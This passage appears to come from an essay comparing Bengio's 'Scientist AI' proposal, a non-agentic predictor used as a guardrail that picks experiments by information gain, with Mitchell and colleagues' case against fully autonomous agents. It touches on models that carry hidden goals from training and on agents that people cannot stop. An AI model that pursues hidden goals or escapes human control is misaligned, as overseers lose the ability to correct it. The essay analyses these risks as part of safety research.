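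The choice of which facts to report also influences people. Bengio and colleagues would answer that each well-formed question has one correct probability, given the data and the system's starting assumptions, so the AI cannot slant its reply. But someone has to think of the question, and a man considering radiotherapy who never asks about faecal leakage won't learn that it is one of the risks. And if a doctor follows whatever the software reports, as some of Utah's reviewers may, the software is in effect making the decision, even if it is called an adviser.

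### Choosing what to investigate

Branwen's claim that advisers will be less intelligent rests on the idea that every problem involves choosing actions. A system that can choose its own training examples or decide what to look at next should learn more than one that takes whatever data people give it. If that is right, even a good adviser has to make choices.

Scientist AI would favour experiments with high information gain, the amount by which their results are expected to reduce uncertainty about the competing theories. If two theories are equally likely, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which is true. A test that is always positive under one theory and always negative under the other removes all of that uncertainty, so it gains 1 bit. A test that is positive 80% of the time under one theory and 20% under the other gains only about 0.28 bits.

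The proponents see choosing experiments by information gain as a way to do research without preferring one state of the world to another. But information gain doesn't measure how important a question is. If a test for the cause of baldness would yield more bits than a test for the cause of childhood leukaemia, information gain would favour the baldness test. The most informative trial might also leave half the patients without a treatment they need. Under the 2025 proposal, people would carry out the experiments, and a guardrail would screen out dangerous or unethical ones. The proposal also expects most systems to specialise in one field. So in practice, people would still choose the field and the ethical limits.

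Bengio and colleagues expect the inference machine to keep improving without learning by acting, because it can practise on examples that the world model generates. More computing power would then make up for its inability to explore. LawZero is still developing the system, so this remains a prediction, and Branwen's argument is a reason to doubt it.

### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argue that the more control people give up to an AI agent, the greater the risks to people, with risks to life the most serious. They rank systems by how much the AI determines what a program does. At the lowest level, the AI's output has no effect on the program's course. At higher levels, it selects tools and then decides whether to continue. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. They count only the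 highest level as fully autonomous, and they think the less autonomous levels offer a better balance of benefit and risk. A defibrillator acts without approval, but it can only wait, pace or shock, so they aren't arguing against it.

Bengio is mainly concerned with a system's goals, while Mitchell is concerned with how much control people keep. A chatbot that can only talk would rank low on Mitchell's scale, but Bengio would still worry about it if its training had given it hidden goals. They would also disagree about an agent that writes and runs its own code under the supervision of a Scientist AI, with no person involved. Bengio and his team could accept such an agent if the Scientist AI proved to be a reliable guardrail, though they say that needs more research. Mitchell and her co-authors would still object, because nobody would be able to stop the agent.

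Proof that a predictor had no hidden goals would address much of Bengio's worry but little of Mitchell's. Software with no goals of its own could still keep renewing metformin for the woman whose kidneys are failing, because it doesn't have access to her blood test. LawZero's theorem doesn't cover unintended mistakes like this one.
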